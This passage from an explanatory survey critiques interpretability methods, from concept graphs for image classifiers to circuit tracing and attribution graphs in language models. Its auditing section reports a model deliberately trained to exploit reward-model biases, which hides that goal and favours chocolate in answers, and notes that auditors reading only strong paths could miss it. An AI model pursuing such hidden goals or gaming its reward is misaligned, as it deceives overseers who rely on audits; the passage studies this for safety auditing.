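Even a perfect probe can't show that the network uses a concept, as the researchers concede. BAGEL's edges are also easy to misread. Each one connects a class to a concept, and its weight estimates how common the concept is in that class. "Four-legged" could have a thick green edge to both cats and dogs, although it is useless for telling them apart. No edges connect concepts to each other, so every path in the graph is one edge long. The graph can show that "pointed ears" becomes readable after "fur texture", but it can't represent one contributing to the other.

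*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) draws edges between concepts. For each image in a set, it scores how strongly each filter, a pattern detector in a convolutional network, is associated with each concept. If the scores for "cornered shape" at one filter rise and fall with those for "digit 7" at a filter in the next layer, the method adds an edge between the two concepts. It measures this relationship with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two sets of scores order the images. It uses the correlation's absolute value, so it also counts a flow between the concepts when high scores for "cornered shape" reliably go with low scores for "digit 7".

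These edges are still correlations. Both sets of scores come from the same pictures run through the same network, so they can be correlated even if nothing passes between the two filters. Mu and colleagues then rescale each row of correlations to add up to 1 and call the results transition probabilities. A concept with correlations of only 0.02 and 0.06 with two later concepts would then appear to turn into them with probabilities of 25% and 75%. Mu and colleagues also call the transitions faithful because both concepts are among the most active at their filters, but this is a much weaker condition than matching the process that produced the output.

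*From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) comes closer to providing what BAGEL lacks. The nodes of its Interlayer Concept Graph are directions in the network's activations, each shown with the part of the image that produced it. Each edge carries an estimate of how much a concept at one layer contributed to a concept at a later one. Several attribution methods can produce these estimates, so the researchers compared them by inserting or deleting concepts between layers and observing the effect. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one, performed best. The graph can describe a single image, including one that the network misclassified, whereas BAGEL describes whole classes.

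### Editing images to measure a concept's effect

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, leave the inside of the network alone. Their method needs only to submit images to a classifier and read its scores, so it also works on commercial systems that keep their activations private. It has four steps:

1. Gemma 3 27B, a language model that accepts images, lists the concepts it finds in a picture.
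2. A segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to each concept.
3. An inpainting model removes one concept at a time and fills the gap with plausible background.
4. The classifier scores the edited picture.

The effect of concept $k$ on image $x$ is the drop in the classifier's confidence in its original answer $\hat y$:

$$s_{x,k} = f_{\hat y}(x) - f_{\hat y}(\tilde x_k)$$

Here $\tilde x_k$ is the picture without the concept. If removing the feathers lowers confidence in "macaw" from 0.90 to 0.30, the feathers score 0.60.

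OCCAM stores the results in a knowledge graph with nodes for classes, images, concepts and individual experiments. Each experiment node holds the score, the mask and the edited picture. To find out whether macaws depend on feathers, a query has to average the relevant experiments, because the graph has no edge recording that dependence. Users can check the average by opening the pictures behind it, which gives them more direct access to the evidence than most explanatory graphs do.

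The researchers compared OCCAM with CE-FAM, which locates concepts using the network's internal activations. They removed the regions chosen by each method from 15,380 images. For ResNet50, removing OCCAM's regions lowered confidence by 47.2% on average, compared with 44.2% for CE-FAM's. The most damaging removal in each image lowered confidence by 93.9% for OCCAM and 84.1% for CE-FAM. Results for two other classifiers were similar. The average counts any removal that raised confidence as zero, so even random changes in confidence would produce a positive average.

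A bigger problem is that the regions differ in size. The paper includes an example report on the macaw class, which a language model wrote from the graph. According to the report, the classifier relies most on "parrot", "tropical bird" and "macaw", and hardly at all on the beak or eye. But removing "macaw" from a picture of a macaw removes the whole bird, while removing the beak leaves most of it. The classifier would lose confidence in the first case however it recognises macaws.

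A fair test would also remove random regions of the same size, but the main comparison has no such control. It excludes only masks that cover at least 99% of the picture. Russo and colleagues correct for size in a later experiment with models that match images and text, but that experiment has no random control either. In it, removing three influential concepts reduced one model's accuracy from 69% to 7%.

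The researchers also checked whether the classifiers were reacting to traces of the editing. They compared the edited and original pictures using the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how much two sets of images differ, and found very little difference. The edited pictures therefore look normal as a group, but a smudge left in place of a beak could still have affected some individual scores.

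An edit can also test something other than the concept it is labelled with. OCCAM lists "youth" among the concepts that influence one model on the volleyball class. Youth can't be masked separately from a person, so the mask presumably covered a young player. If so, the graph would record the effect of deleting a person as an effect of youth.

To test whether the graph format itself helps, the researchers had a language model write reports on five classes, giving it the same evidence in three forms. Four other language models and 30 crowd workers rated the reports from 1 to 5. Reports from the graph averaged 4.78, against 4.31 for plain text and 4.23 for a structured file without graph relations. Among the human raters, the graph's lead over plain text was only 0.15 points. The raters compared the reports with sets of images, so their scores mostly measure plausibility.

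### Following features through a language model

OCCAM measures what affects a classifier's answer but not where in the network the effect occurs. For language models, researchers have built graphs that follow features from one layer to the next. A sparse autoencoder supplies the features, so nobody has to list the concepts in advance, although another training run may produce different features.

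In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) built an early graph of this kind for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The graph has about 300,000 nodes, one for each of the 24,576 features at each of 12 layers. The researchers ran 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and used Pearson correlation to measure how closely each feature's activity matched that of every feature in the next layer. The correlation is 1 when two features rise and fall in perfect proportion.

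A feature counted as passed through if its correlation with some feature in the next model layer was at least 0.95, and as disappeared if not. A feature with no such match in the previous model layer counted as new. One feature that responded to panic passed through six model layers, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Most features did not last that long. More than half appeared or disappeared from one model layer to the next, and in later model layers the share reached 80%.

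Those percentages depend heavily on the 0.95 threshold. An experimenter chose it by looking at pairs of features and judging whether their descriptions meant the same thing. GPT-3.5 had written the descriptions, and some were wrong. It described one feature as words related to padding or cushioning, but the feature responded to the words "pad" and "pads". The threshold also makes gradual changes look abrupt. A feature for long number sequences had a correlation of 0.82 with a feature for phone numbers in the next layer. The second may be a narrower version of the first, but the 0.95 rule doesn't connect them.

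A feature might also seem to disappear because the next autoencoder failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues looked for the missing features in the part of the activations that the next autoencoder could not rebuild, and found no sign of them. They suggest that these features may have split or merged.

The researchers also looked for logic gates. They defined the necessity of an earlier feature as the share of a later feature's activity during which the earlier one is also active. When two earlier features both had a necessity of nearly 1, the researchers read the later feature as "A and B". For example, a feature for Estonia followed one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. But an AND gate also requires the later feature to be active whenever A and B both are, which necessity doesn't test. Suppose A and B are active together on 100 tokens, and the later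 feature is active on 10 of those and nowhere else. Both necessities are 1, yet the later feature is active on only 10% of the tokens where A and B are both active.

Balcells and colleagues tested whether the correlations reflected real influence by switching off earlier features one at a time and measuring the change in later ones. The average effect increased with correlation, but they call the correlation measures weak indicators of the true causal effect. The edges of such a graph are still useful for deciding which interventions to try first.

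### Later work on feature flow

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, compare the features' directions, which avoids processing millions of tokens. They measure the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. They found that in Gemma 2 2B this predicted well which features were active together, although Balcells and colleagues had earlier found it less useful.

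Their graph also shows where a feature came from. Each layer of a language model receives a running total of the information so far, called the residual stream. The layer's attention component brings in information from other tokens, its MLP component transforms the result, and both add their output to the total. If a feature closely matches one in the incoming stream but nothing the components added, the researchers infer that the model carried it over. If it matches only something a component added, it is probably new. If it matches both, the model layer probably modified an existing feature.

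The researchers tested these edges by removing the closest earlier feature and checking whether the later one switched off. This worked much better than removing one of the five closest at random. For carried-over features, though, the test confirms that the model passed the signal on but shows little about how the model computes with it. The stream passes its contents forward, so removing a direction at one point also removes most of any nearly identical direction at the next. When a later feature had several active predecessors, removing one had a smaller effect, which suggests that the others kept it active.

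The newest work changes the features instead of how they are matched. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the features at each model layer to predict those at the next, without changing the language model itself. In GPT-2 Large, a feature's five strongest connections to the next model layer held 55% of its total connection weight, compared with 23% for ordinary sparse autoencoders. This concentration makes it easier to follow how features change between model layers. A feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from model layer 14 to 17, while a feature for speech split into one for what someone said and one for who said it.

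The graph is tidier partly because the researchers trained the features to make it tidier, and they acknowledge that their connection scores overlap with this training goal. They put more weight on interventions. Removing the most active features changed the output by an average of 0.216 on their scale across eight models, compared with 0.185 for an alternative method that trains features to preserve the output. This is evidence that the features matter, but not that the speech feature caused the two that replaced it. The paper doesn't include a complete causal trace of any feature through the model.

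All these feature graphs describe patterns across many texts or in the autoencoders' weights. Researchers use attribution graphs to study which features mattered for one particular answer.

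## Tracing one answer through a language model

Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph for one prompt and one predicted word. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic and describe it in *Circuit Tracing*. They build a more readable substitute for part of the language model, correct it so that it matches the original on the chosen prompt, and draw the graph from the corrected substitute. Then they change features in the original model and check whether it responds as the graph predicts. They worked with a small research model with 18 model layers and with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

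### A readable substitute for the neurons

Neurons make poor nodes because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. Sparse autoencoders can recover features from the activations at one point in the model, but they don't show how an MLP component turned its input into its output. A transcoder learns that step by predicting the MLP's output from its input, using only a few features at a time.

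Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, where "cross-layer" refers to model layers, not graph layers. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one model layer, and can contribute to the MLP output at that model layer and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at model layer $\ell$, the activations of the features there are

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^\ell\, x^\ell\right)$$

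Each row of the encoder matrix $W_{enc}^\ell$ describes the pattern that one feature responds to. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so most features are inactive on any given token. The transcoder then estimates the MLP output by adding up the contributions of all the features at that model layer and earlier ones:

$$\hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

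Training reduces the squared difference between this estimate and the real output $y^\ell$, and penalises the transcoder for using many features at once. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active on average, and an error of 21.7%.

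Letting features contribute to later model layers shortens the paths through the graph. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model should answer "Denmark". When the researchers used a separate transcoder for each model layer, the graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features at the first model layer. On a prompt of this kind, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with the per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder.

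The merger can also hide real interactions between features. In the longer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several model layers. The shorter graph doesn't show this. If the original model does work that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but less faithful to the model.

### How often the substitute gives the same answer

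A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLPs and keeps the original attention components. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original about 50% of the time.

That figure comes from short passages that Ameisen and colleagues took at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, after removing the books. They kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, to filter out uninteresting ones. The replacement model would probably match the original more often on ordinary text, which is full of tokens that are easy to predict. But the test doesn't cover tokens that the original model got wrong, which may be the ones that most need explaining.

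Other match rates are hard to compare with this one. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but it used prompts from the memory tasks it studied, with 50 prompts for each stage of the task. The two figures therefore don't show progress from 50% to nearly 100%.

Much of the problem comes from errors accumulating across layers. A small error at one model layer changes the input to the next, so the transcoder there receives activations unlike those it was trained on. When the replacement model runs by itself, it differs too much from the original to support a graph of a specific answer.

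### Correcting the substitute for one prompt

To correct the transcoder's errors, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model on the prompt and record its activations. They subtract the transcoder's estimate from the true MLP output at each model layer and token position, then add the difference back as a constant. In the graph, these constants are error nodes. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can interpret them.

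The researchers also hold the attention pattern and the normalisation factor fixed at their recorded values. The attention pattern sets how much information each token position takes from each earlier one, and the normalisation factor is the number by which the model divides its activations to keep them at a manageable size. Both normally depend nonlinearly on the activations. With both fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is proportional to the first feature's activation.

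The result is a local replacement model, which exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original model, but only on this prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this is because each prompt needs its own error terms.

### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. A feature that is active at two token positions gets two nodes, much as Maria's credit score had a copy for each day. The edges carry a number where the loan graph had a relation name. From a source feature $s$ to a target $t$, the number is

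$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection. To get $w_{s\to t}$, the software adds up all the direct routes from the source's output to the target's input, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention components. Routes that pass through another feature don't count, because they appear in the graph as separate steps.

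A positive edge pushes the target up and a negative edge pushes it down. The sum of the incoming edges is the target's preactivation, its value before JumpReLU applies the threshold. Suppose a feature has three inputs of 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3. Its preactivation is

$$1.2 + 0.6 - 0.3 = 1.5$$

The edge of 1.2 might be the product of a source activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.6. Without that input, the preactivation would be 0.3. If the feature's threshold is 0.5, losing the input would switch the feature off.

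This calculation covers only the direct effect. If the first source also helps to activate the second, removing the first would shrink the 0.6 as well, and the preactivation would fall below 0.3. Finding a feature's total effect requires following all its paths.

### Pruning by indirect influence

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove most of the graph before looking at it. They rank the nodes by their influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths.

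They first replace every edge with its absolute value and rescale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1. The three inputs above become shares of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the influence matrix is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As in the loan graph, $A^2$ covers the paths of two steps and $A^3$ those of three. Each path counts for the product of its shares. The series comes to an end because computation only runs forward through the model, so no path can return to its starting point.

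Suppose the output gets half of its input from the feature in the example and another 20% directly from that feature's first source. The first source's total influence on the output is then

$$0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.57 \approx 0.49$$

Because the method uses absolute values, two inputs of +5 and −5 each get a large share even though they cancel out. For the same reason, a node that suppresses the answer can rank as high as one that promotes it.

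With the default settings, the software keeps the nodes that account for roughly 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth as many nodes and one five-hundredth as many edges, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. For long prompts, even building the full graph takes a lot of computing resources. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features from the start, partly because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

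Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much a graph explains. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens rather than from error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that does not come from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. It is more lenient because a path that begins at an error node and then runs through several features counts partly toward completeness but not toward replacement.

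The two scores can differ widely. In the graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. When each model layer had its own transcoder, completeness was almost the same at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Most nodes still had well-explained inputs, but nearly two-thirds of the influence on the output started from errors.

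Pruning lowers the scores further, because each removed node then counts as an error. This is what happened to one graph, for another invented acronym, at different thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

A person can take in 55 nodes in one sitting, but in this case nearly a third of the weighted input is no longer explained.

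### An invented acronym

The researchers gave the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it continued with "DAG". They had made up the name, so the model couldn't have memorised the acronym.

Even the pruned graph was too detailed to read directly, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features into supernodes by hand. For example, they grouped three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts and with different capitalisation. For this prompt it only mattered that the word starts with a D, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. Software can also propose such groups, but they found no automatic method that covered every grouping they needed.

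The simplified graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right place in the acronym. These lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole, partly through a group of features for "DA" followed by another letter. Other features respond to the unfinished acronym and the N already in it. "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly steers attention, which the method doesn't explain.

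To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one supernode at a time in the original model by setting its features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" group, as the graph predicted.

The result for the letter A was less clear. Suppressing its group barely affected the answer until the researchers set it to −5 times its normal value. They point out that this group had only one feature, while the group for D had six, and that its influence on the answer was indirect. That may explain the weak effect, but −5 times the normal value is far outside anything the model would produce by itself. The mortgage experiment with amplified racial signals had the same weakness.

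### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences in training.

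In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. These two paths meet at features that promote "Austin". The graph also has direct positive edges from Dallas to Austin, which skip Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave completions that weren't capitals.

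In the most convincing test, the researchers replaced the model's Texas features with California ones. To find the California features, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although those that weren't US states sometimes needed a stronger intervention.

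*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph like this explains the substitute first, and the original only if the substitute is faithful. It also grants that the Sacramento result is partly independent of the substitute, because the features came from the transcoder but the answer came from Haiku. If the substitute misrepresented Haiku, the effects it predicted would tend not to appear. The swap is good evidence that Haiku can use a representation of the state to choose the capital, but it doesn't measure how much of the original answer went through Texas and how much took the shortcut.

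Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the Dallas graph is not typical. They say this share is difficult to quantify, and it is their own judgement of their method. The cases they published are the successes, and they write that even those graphs capture only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Why an exact match doesn't prove the same mechanism

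The local replacement model matches the original exactly because of its error nodes, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes as absorbing whatever the transcoders fail to capture. A transcoder that had learned nothing and always output zero would also give a perfect match, since the error nodes would then contain the whole MLP output.

Even a better transcoder, once corrected by an error node, can match the original on one input without computing the same thing. Suppose the original computes $x^2$ and the substitute computes $2x$. For $x = 3$, the original gives 9 and the substitute gives 6, so the error node adds 3 to make them agree. A test of the local replacement model keeps the error node fixed, so when $x$ changes to 4, the original gives 16 but the corrected substitute gives $8 + 3 = 11$.

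The real test is therefore to change something and compare the responses, as Ameisen and colleagues did. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph gave that feature. The rank correlation was 0.72, so features with more influence in the graph usually had a larger effect, though there were many exceptions.

They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original and compared the effects. One model layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further model layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations better but did slightly worse on this test, so adding features may make a graph more complete without making it more faithful.

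Some of the successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. Lindsey and colleagues admit that the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to appear in their experiments, because it follows from the same fixed weights that they used to draw the edge. If the graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word, then suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B. The more informative result is whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely. The researchers also usually tried several ranges of model layers and reported the one with the largest effect, and they kept attention frozen throughout. For these reasons, they give the most weight to changes in the model's answer.

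The sum 36 + 59 shows how the substitute can shape the explanation. Haiku's graph for it has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the researchers suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the estimated size but added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

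The last-digit path uses features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Other researchers have evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. In a joint account of replications at several organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" this kind of geometry into separate features. The interventions therefore support the claim that the last digit and the size of the sum have separate paths, but don't establish that the model itself has a lookup table.

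*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one possible remedy, Jacobian matching, which trains the transcoder to match both the original's output and how that output changes when the input changes. In the example above, this would penalise $2x$ for having the wrong slope at $x = 3$, where $x^2$ rises three times as fast.

### Explaining where the model attends

Freezing attention leaves a large gap in the explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer, which shows that the model copied the name but not why it picked that word. The graph was just as unhelpful for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. It traced Haiku's choice, option B, to the letter B in the list of options. Ameisen and colleagues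 call their graphs essentially useless in many cases like these.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, published an extension in July 2025. An attention component contains many attention heads, and each head scores every pair of token positions to decide where to take information from. The position doing the looking is the query and the position it looks at is the key. If $x_q$ and $x_k$ are the residual streams at these positions, the score is $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix belonging to the head. Writing each residual stream as a sum of features, with activations $a$ and directions $v$, turns the score into a sum over pairs of features:

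$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\right)$$

The score also includes terms for biases and reconstruction errors. Each pair of features has a number for how much it raised or lowered the score. The extended graph also records how much each head contributed to each edge, so a reader can trace an edge to the heads behind it and then to the pairs of features that directed those heads.

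For Aunt Sally, the important heads detected names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers selected roughly 3% to 10% of the heads and prevented them from detecting the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally". Haiku then suggested generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

In the multiple-choice question, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the text of option B. Suppressing the feature there and adding it to another option changed Haiku's choice. Kamath and colleagues couldn't work out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs.

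Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One set of attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and another when they didn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. The researchers had expected the model to retrieve the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

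With this extension, the number of possible routes through attention heads between two distant transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of model layers. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues went back to sparse autoencoders, with one at every model layer, so that each edge spans a single step. But effects that pass through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they can't simply be added as 1.2, 0.6 and −0.3 were in the example. The method also explains a head's score for only one position at a time, although positions compete for attention. A head may attend to "Sally" mainly because something has lowered the scores of the other words, and finding that still takes manual work.

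Another approach is to change the language model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2 extra training so that its heads would connect fewer positions. After this training, 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads were enough to account for 90% of the attention behind an average edge. The graph is simpler because the training simplified the model, so it explains the retrained model rather than the original GPT-2.

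### Replications and improvements

Other groups have rebuilt the method for models that anyone can download. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released an open-source library, Circuit Tracer, and the research group EleutherAI released another. The joint account by Lindsey and colleagues includes a Dallas graph for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a much weaker model than Haiku. That graph also has a path through Texas alongside shortcuts to Austin.

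The company Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the starting year was close to a particular value, while others did so whatever the year. One feature promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. These findings differ somewhat from an earlier analysis of the same behaviour, and Goodfire's researchers think the features tied to particular values are probably a result of how transcoders learn. Replication has shown that the method produces sensible graphs when other researchers use it, but not that different methods find the same mechanism.

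*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, and relied on human experts to derive the final circuits. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapted it to models that generate images by removing noise step by step. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, not a whole image. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) looked for patterns in attribution graphs that distinguish sound reasoning steps from faulty ones.

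Training the transcoders still takes a lot of computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, with 5 million features and more training text, they estimate about 3,844 hours. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a library meant to make larger-scale training easier. Lindsey and colleagues found in the replications that separate transcoders for each model layer, which take less computing time to train, did worse than cross-layer ones but not dramatically so, and they may be good enough for many purposes.

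Newer transcoders have improved the scores a little. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the number of active features vary between model layers while keeping the total fixed. Over 100 prompts, the average replacement score was 0.617, compared with 0.577 when every model layer had the same number of active features. Completeness rose only from 0.894 to 0.902.

A higher replacement score doesn't necessarily mean that the replacement model is a better substitute for the original. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) treats the score as a measure of reconstruction, separate from how well the whole replacement model works without corrections. In an example from the joint account, researchers trained GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the uncorrected replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The distance between the predictions, measured as KL divergence, fell from 0.33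 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

### Auditing a model with attribution graphs

The Haiku study came out five months after the model's commercial release in October 2024. Its purpose was to discover mechanisms, not to decide whether the model was safe. Lindsey and colleagues think attribution graphs could eventually help with safety audits, for instance by exposing deception or hidden goals. They warn that for now the method would very probably miss important reasoning, and that finding no problem would be only slight evidence that a model is safe.

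They also tried it on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One such bias favoured chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases were active, but their path to the answer was weak, and several unrelated paths were stronger. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". An auditor who looked only at the strongest paths could have missed the ones that revealed the hidden goal.

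Attribution graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity explains the answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default and which familiar names suppress. When Haiku invents an answer, it may be because these features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the fictional Michael Batkin. Similarly, if the bank's model refused Maria a loan because a feature for steady income failed to activate, the graph of her refusal would not include that feature, and someone would have to think of comparing her application with a successful one.

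Error nodes can make the method fail. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could see the features behind the refusal but couldn't trace what had activated them.

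## Choosing, grouping and naming the nodes

Lindsey and colleagues made the Texas node in their Dallas graph by grouping features by hand, since nothing inside Haiku is labelled "Texas". *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports that this grouping can take one to two researcher-hours per graph. Several groups have now automated it with software that follows written rules, which makes it easier to see what each step discards.

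### From hundreds of features to a few labels

Patel and colleagues use Gemma 2 2B with a separate transcoder for each layer. GPT-5 mini, a language model from OpenAI, does the annotation in four steps.

First, it describes each feature using five excerpts of text in which the feature was strongly active, along with the words that the feature most promotes and suppresses. It writes a label of up to five words and a short elaboration. For example, it labels a feature that responds to the word "Dallas" as "Dallas (city)". It labels another as "say capital city" because that feature is active on words like "in" and "the" just before place names and seems to promote the next word. The label is unlikely to reflect what the feature does outside those excerpts. One feature in the Dallas graph was labelled "capital (economics)" because its excerpts were about loans and capital markets.

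Second, GPT-5 mini sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, or leaves them out. It receives their descriptions, the prompt and Gemma's three most likely next words. It doesn't receive the features' model layers, their positions in the prompt or the edges between them, so it can group features with similar descriptions even if they lie on different paths. This can create a spurious path, just as merging the two copies of Maria's credit score did. Suppose the Dallas features activate one Texas feature and a different Texas feature promotes "Austin", but the two Texas features aren't connected. If both are in the same supernode, the graph shows a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin.

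Third, the remaining features are processed in batches of 50. Each joins an existing group, stays ungrouped or, rarely, starts a new group. Finally, a refinement step merges equivalent groups, moves misplaced features and drops groups with no clear connection to the prompt or the answer. On 15 test graphs, refinement reduced the average from 11.1 groups with 250 features to 8.3 groups with 208.

Dropping irrelevant groups makes the graph easier to read, but the annotating model has to judge relevance by the reasoning it would expect.

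In a graph of Maria's refusal, this step might drop a group of features for a religion that her application never mentions, even though an auditor would want to see that group.

The whole process costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and about 60 cents for one with 585.

### Comparing the labels with human ones

Patel and colleagues compared their supernodes with human-made ones on 15 graphs, for prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They had a language model describe each supernode, then tested the description in two ways. In feature detection, a language model has to pick the one feature out of ten that belongs to the supernode. In text detection, it has to pick the five texts out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

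| Supernodes | Features grouped | Groups | Feature detection | Text detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Pipeline, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Pipeline, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | – | 10% | 50% |

The researchers conclude that the automatic supernodes are as interpretable as the human ones, or slightly more so. The text detection results support the claim that they are as interpretable. The automatic supernodes' lead in feature detection is weaker evidence, because the pipeline groups features by comparing their descriptions, and this test also compares descriptions.

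The wrong options in the test also come from ungrouped features. If a person puts five Texas features in a supernode and leaves out ten others, one of those ten may appear as a "wrong" answer. A pipeline that groups every Texas feature avoids this problem, which may be why its score stays near 82% when it processes the top 200 features but reaches 93% when it processes them all.

A more specific test used 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about other countries. In 97 of them, the pipeline produced a supernode for the state or country that links the city to the capital. It missed the relevant features in two, and the pruned graph for the last contained none. When the researchers set the intermediate supernode to zero in Gemma, the probability of the correct answer fell, and it rose when they doubled the supernode, whether or not Gemma had originally answered correctly.

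So these groups affect the answer. But GPT-5 mini has presumably learned that Dallas is in Texas, and it receives Gemma's predicted answers, so it has strong hints about which group to form. The success rate could be much lower for mechanisms that nobody expects.

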